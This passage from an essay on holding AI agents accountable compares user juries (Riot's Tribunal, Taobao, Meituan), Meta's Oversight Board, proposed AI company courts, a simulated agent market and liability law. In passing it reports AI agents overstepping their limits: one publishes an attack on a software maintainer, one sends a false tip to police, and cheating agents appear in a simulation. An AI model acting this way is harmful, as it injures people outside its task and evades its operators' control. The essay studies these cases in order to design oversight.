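These remedies limit the agent or put pressure on the people behind it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) explains why punishing the agent itself makes little sense. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, which agents don't by default. A developer could build agents that value them, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Kolt adds that agents often do harm because they are incompetent rather than disloyal, and a penalty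 doesn't make an agent more competent.

It makes sense to choose the narrowest restriction that stops the harm. If MJ Rathbun had needed permission to publish, it could have kept offering code without being able to post an attack on a maintainer. A full suspension can also hurt people who rely on the agent, which is one reason Kolt thinks termination will often be impractical.

Changing the agent's instructions is probably the quickest remedy. An operator can add the verdict and the panel's reasons to the instructions, and the agent will read them before its next task. This works only if the operator cooperates, and the agent may still misapply what it reads.

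### Juries on game and shopping platforms

Several companies have let their users judge the conduct of people and businesses in a very large number of cases. These cases did not involve AI agents, but the results show how juries of users perform when they have to keep up with the volume of cases on a busy platform.

Riot Games opened the Tribunal in May 2011 for its online team game League of Legends. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) write in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that a player came before the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches. Reviewers saw up to five of those matches, with the chat logs and scores but no names, and a majority vote decided whether to punish the player. About 100 to 150 people voted on each case, according to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*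 (2015), and penalties ranged from a week's ban to a permanent one. Players had cast 105 million votes by March 2013.

Jeffrey Lin, who led Riot's work on player behaviour, said that the Tribunal agreed with the company's own staff about 80% of the time and that the staff were less lenient. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side punished. PCGamesN's *League of Legends tribunal study reveals 92.7% of summoners are punished* reports one player's count of the last 100,000 cases before the Tribunal closed, 92.7% of which ended in punishment. If the staff would have punished at least as many of those cases, the two sides must have agreed on at least 85% of them, so the 80% figure must come from a different mix of cases.

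Lin defended the error rate in *League of Legends* in a forum post quoted by Khaw (2013). He pointed out that players who deserve their bans don't go to the forums to say so. He said some well-behaved players had received undeserved warnings or temporary bans, but he knew of none who had lost five times and been banned permanently. Requiring several verdicts before the harshest penalty is a good safeguard. If each panel wrongly punished one innocent player in ten, and the panels' mistakes were independent, only one innocent player in 100,000 would receive five wrong verdicts in a row. In practice it would happen more often, because panels tend to make the same mistakes.

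Riot at first rewarded reviewers for correct votes with game currency worth about two US cents, by Blackburn and Kwak's estimate. Riot Games' *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) says this reward created a built-in bias and calls the Tribunal "sometimes wildly inaccurate". When more than 90% of cases end in punishment, a reviewer who always votes to punish without reading the cases will collect nearly every reward. Organisers of panels on agents should pay members for their time, not for agreeing with the majority.

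Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014, officially to upgrade it, according to Kotaku's *League Of Legends Is Bringing Back An Old System*. Four years later, Riot said the Tribunal wouldn't return soon because it was slow and inaccurate. By then Riot had used what it learned from the Tribunal to build automated systems that could issue a penalty in less than 15 minutes. This is the closest example of a company turning a community's verdicts into automatic enforcement, although it mostly concerned abusive chat. It also shows a risk in overseeing agents this way, because a company that closes its panels stops getting the fresh verdicts it needs to check whether the automated system's decisions still match the community's.

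The Chinese shopping site Taobao has kept people involved for longer. Liu's *You Be the Judge* describes its public jury, which began in 2012. For each case, Taobao draws 13 jurors at random from four million volunteers, and they have 48 hours to vote, without talking to the parties or one another. The juries have decided 16 million cases. Taobao can enforce a verdict by freezing a payment, taking money from a seller's deposit, lowering a user's rating or barring the loser from the site. A party who disagrees can ask staff to review the case. Jurors' comments led Taobao to adjust more than 140 of its rules in 2013 alone.

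The deposit is the feature most worth copying. If a site required one before admitting an agent, it could compensate victims even when it couldn't find the operator. The deposit would have to be small enough for hobbyists to afford, so it would cover a volunteer's wasted afternoon but not a destroyed archive. Bans are weaker, since a Taobao employee admitted to Liu that sellers can open a new shop with someone else's identity papers.

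Xianyu, the second-hand market linked to Taobao, uses juries of 17. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,000 disputes decided by juries of the same size on an online shopping platform. Finding enough volunteers for a case typically took several days. Sellers won 62.6% of the cases, although buyers supplied more than twice as much evidence. The researchers suggest that professional sellers know better what counts as proof, though buyers may also have brought many weak complaints. If the researchers are right, a developer that appears before hundreds of panels will have a similar advantage over a volunteer who brings one complaint. Organisers could assign someone to help complainants prepare.

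On Meituan, a food delivery service, users vote on whether a customer's bad review should appear on a restaurant's page. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that more than six million people have registered as jurors. They must pass a test of five mock cases, and the company decides any case that attracts too few votes. One user complained that jurors vote for whichever side is funnier or more polite. Another said she often felt she was guessing what the majority would think. She also noticed that couriers, who are at the centre of many disputes, cannot give their side. People harmed by an agent could easily be left out in the same way when the formal dispute is between a user and a developer.

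### The agent acts before the verdict

All these juries judge conduct after it has happened. The table shows how many times one agent acting once a minute could repeat a mistake while waiting for a verdict.

| Time until a decision | Example | Repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Upper end for Riot's automated penalties | 15 |
| 73 minutes | Median Taobao jury | 73 |
| 48 hours | Voting period for Taobao jurors | 2,880 |
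| Two weeks to a month | Feedback from the Tribunal | About 20,000 to 43,000 |

The Taobao median comes from Kwan and colleagues. A hundred copies of the agent would multiply every figure by 100. The wait can also start long before anyone complains. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and a faster jury could not have shortened that delay.

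Blackburn and Kwak estimated that the Tribunal needed about 126 seconds per case by dividing the number of votes per case by the rate at which votes arrived across the whole system. This figure measures how many cases the Tribunal could finish in a year, not how long a player waited. Adding jurors increases the number of finished cases, but it doesn't shorten the wait much if the delay comes from collecting hundreds of reports first.

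Speed seemed to matter for the players too. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* reports that when Riot told punished players only what kind of behaviour they were punished for, 50% avoided another punishable offence for three months. When Riot also sent them the Tribunal's judgement and the offending chat, the rate was 70%. It reached 92% with automated reports that arrived within ten minutes of the offence. These are Riot's own figures, and the automated system may have handled different offences, so speed may not explain the whole improvement. The increase from 50% to 70% is another reason to send operators the panel's explanation along with its verdict.

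Pausing the disputed kind of action as soon as a complaint arrives can limit the damage, but people will misuse an automatic pause. The game Dota 2 automatically muted anyone who collected enough reports, and players said that others used reports to harass innocent people. A pause should therefore cover only that kind of action and end after a fixed time unless a panel renews it.

Other actions need approval before the agent takes them at all. Asking first is worthwhile when

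*q × h × (1 − u) > a*

where *q* is the chance that the action is wrong, *h* is the harm it would then do, *u* is the share of that harm a later verdict could undo, and *a* is the cost of asking. In an invented example, one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $5,000, and it takes a dollar's worth of someone's time to check. With no backup, the expected loss is $5 and the agent should ask. If a backup would recover 90% of the loss, the expected loss falls to 50 cents and the agent can go ahead.

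An agent should ask for a verdict before it starts any new kind of action on a large scale, even if each instance is trivial. If it is about to send the same email to 2,880 customers, for example, the emails are probably all acceptable or all unacceptable, so judging the first one does nearly as much good as judging them all. A site could also limit unfamiliar actions to, say, ten a day until a panel has judged one.

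Some harms appear only after the deadline for a remedy has passed. Taobao's payment service held a buyer's money for up to 15 days, long enough to inspect most goods. But nobody can tell whether rose seeds are genuine until months after planting, and Liu recounts that counterfeit seeds flooded the market until it collapsed. An agent that corrupts a backup without anyone noticing poses the same problem. The options are to check the work beforehand or to hold the operator's deposit until any harm would have appeared.

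It also matters who gives the approval. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to respond to comments without asking, so a rule requiring the operator's consent would have achieved little. When the risk falls on a project's maintainers, they should approve the action. But Kolt warns that relying heavily on people to supervise agents defeats much of the purpose of using them, so communities will have to require approval for only a short list of actions.

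### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, about which posts to remove. Darmon and Reed consider it largely a failure. By their count, it decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, about one a week, while Meta made hundreds of billions of decisions. They blame its part-time members, its divided management and its position outside the company. They also complain that its rulings extended only to "identical content with parallel context", so a decision about one post applied to very few others.

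They overstate the Board's weakness when they write that it could only make recommendations, which Meta was free to reject. Under the Board's charter, its decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Only its advice on wider policy is optional. The best defence of the Board rests on that advice, because a recommendation that Meta accepts can change how the company treats millions of posts. The Board can therefore have more influence than one would expect from the number of cases it decides, but Meta determines how much more by choosing which recommendations to accept.

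The Board has also ruled against Meta in public. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but found that Meta had been wrong to make it indefinite, and told the company to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Meta then limited the suspension to two years. A panel that suspends an agent should therefore state how long the suspension lasts and what the operator must do to end it.

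### Two proposals from August 2026

Darmon and Reed think an AI company should have its own court to interpret its constitution. A user who objected to something the model did would press a button and write a few sentences. The model could also flag cases where it was unsure how to apply its rules. Software would then sort the flags by whether the rules were already clear, whether principles conflicted and whether the question affected many users. It might also require a minimum number of people to have raised the same issue.

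Five to seven full-time judges would choose among the remaining cases and investigate them directly, without lawyers arguing for each side. They would invite written briefs from the public and publish reasoned opinions. The company would use the opinions to train its next model. Current models could also look them up while working, which needs no retraining and could take effect the same day.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who advised Anthropic on its constitution for Claude, later made a related proposal in *My recent visit to Anthropic* on Marginal Revolution. A panel of diverse AIs with different prompts would check whether Claude and other models follow their constitutions, and report its concerns to a board of human adjudicators. The board would work like an independent judiciary and have authority over changes and remedies.

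Cowen's panel would not have to wait for a complaint, so it could find harms that no victim had noticed. But its members may share blind spots, as AI jurors often do. The panel would also look only for departures from the constitution. An agent that fixed every easy bug in matplotlib might follow its constitution and still harm the project's beginners.

Both proposals are weakest on independence. Darmon and Reed would start with judges who work for the company because, they argue, judging a model's behaviour takes technical knowledge and only the company can change the model. But the company could lend technical staff to outside judges and carry out their rulings, as Meta does with the Board's decisions on posts. Moving the court inside the company would end the conflict that slowed the Board down, but largely because the judges could no longer resist their employer.

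Judges who expect the company to renew their contracts have an obvious reason to choose something milder than ordering a profitable agent to stop sending messages without approval. Fixed terms, pay that the company can't cut and a public record of every ruling it refused to follow would help. Darmon and Reed suggest that outsiders, public officials or judges elected by users could join later. Cowen wants the adjudicators to resemble an independent judiciary, but doesn't explain who would appoint them or what would happen if the company ignored them.

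Darmon and Reed also cite the history of company towns, where one employer owned the houses and made the rules. The US Supreme Court eventually made these towns respect free speech, so the example supports outside review at least as much as it supports an internal court.

The people affected would have even less power than the judges. Darmon and Reed open with a chemical manufacturer that uses Claude to write its groundwater reports. Claude finds that someone is falsifying the figures and that a nearby town's water supply is contaminated. The flag button would be on the manufacturer's screen, and the manufacturer has no reason to press it, though Claude might flag the case itself. The townspeople could send the court a brief only after it had accepted the case, and only if they recognised their town in whatever the court published about the manufacturer's confidential work.

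A brief lets them comment but gives them no vote and no right to a remedy. They have no role in Cowen's short outline. A company could do better by letting anyone file a complaint, whether or not they use the product, and by reserving some seats for people from the kind of community involved. It could also accept a community's verdict on what an agent may do on that community's own site, so that its court would decide only what the model should learn from that verdict.

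### What it costs to complain

A free complaint button would attract many complaints, some of them false. Charging a fee or fining people for false complaints would reduce the number, but it could also discourage real victims. Ng and Shen (2026) tested a procedure of this kind in a simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen AI agents, all running on the same model and told to care only about themselves, traded goods for 200 rounds. Either side of a trade could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 "trolls", which were programmed to cheat every time.

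In one version, a cheated agent could file a complaint for a fee of 1 point. An adjudicator checked the public record of trades. A guilty trader paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3, while a false or invalid complaint cost the filer another 2. A successful complaint therefore gained the victim 2 points, and a failed one lost 3. Filing was worthwhile only if

*2p − 3(1 − p) > 0*

where *p* is the chance of success, so the victim had to be more than 60% sure of winning.

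Honest agents earned an average of 852 points over the whole run with this procedure, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to one another. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to the fee and the fine, which they say deterred agents from complaining. That is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The adjudicator could look up who had cheated, so a real victim should have been almost certain of winning. Nearly a third of the shortfall arose in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. The penalty could never have deterred the trolls, because their programming didn't take it into account. Some of the difference may also be chance, since each version was run only once.

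The best result, 1,556 points, came from a mediator that was free for both sides and guaranteed delivery when they used it. This is consistent with the case for preventing serious harm rather than judging it afterwards. The experiment is weak evidence about human complainants, who may care more about an apology or a principle than about a few points. Still, there is little reason to charge volunteers who have already lost hours because of an agent. Organisers could make filing free and penalise only people who knowingly lie or who keep filing complaints that panels reject.

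### How ordinary liability law compares

A victim may also be able to sue. Unlike a panel, a court can order someone to hand over an action log, award damages and seize property to pay them. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and much of the harm agents do, such as writing one bad encyclopedia article, is too small to justify one. A panel is well suited to such cases because it can reach a verdict in days and considers norms that the law doesn't enforce.

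It is often unclear whom to sue. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* (2024) notes that courts have treated earlier bots, such as those that trade shares or copy websites, as tools of the people who use them. It proposes starting from the same presumption for AI agents, so the user would be responsible unless the agent had wildly exceeded its instructions. Courts or a specialised tribunal would work out the details case by case. The author calls the proposal speculative.

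On that approach, MJ Rathbun's operator, who let the agent act freely, would probably be held responsible for the article about Scott Shambaugh. But Shambaugh would first have to identify the operator, who came forward only anonymously. The developer is even harder to hold responsible. On 2 December 2026, Rossini (2026) concluded in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for the developers of AI models. A verdict that leads a developer to change its model could therefore achieve something a lawsuit against the operator could not.

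The two systems could also affect each other. Courts often look at trade customs when deciding whether someone took reasonable care, so a series of published verdicts might help a victim show what careful operators do. This gives a company a reason to limit what its own court publishes, because the next person to sue will quote any opinion that its agent behaved unacceptably. The company's lawyers would probably press for narrow opinions, or for none when someone had been badly hurt.
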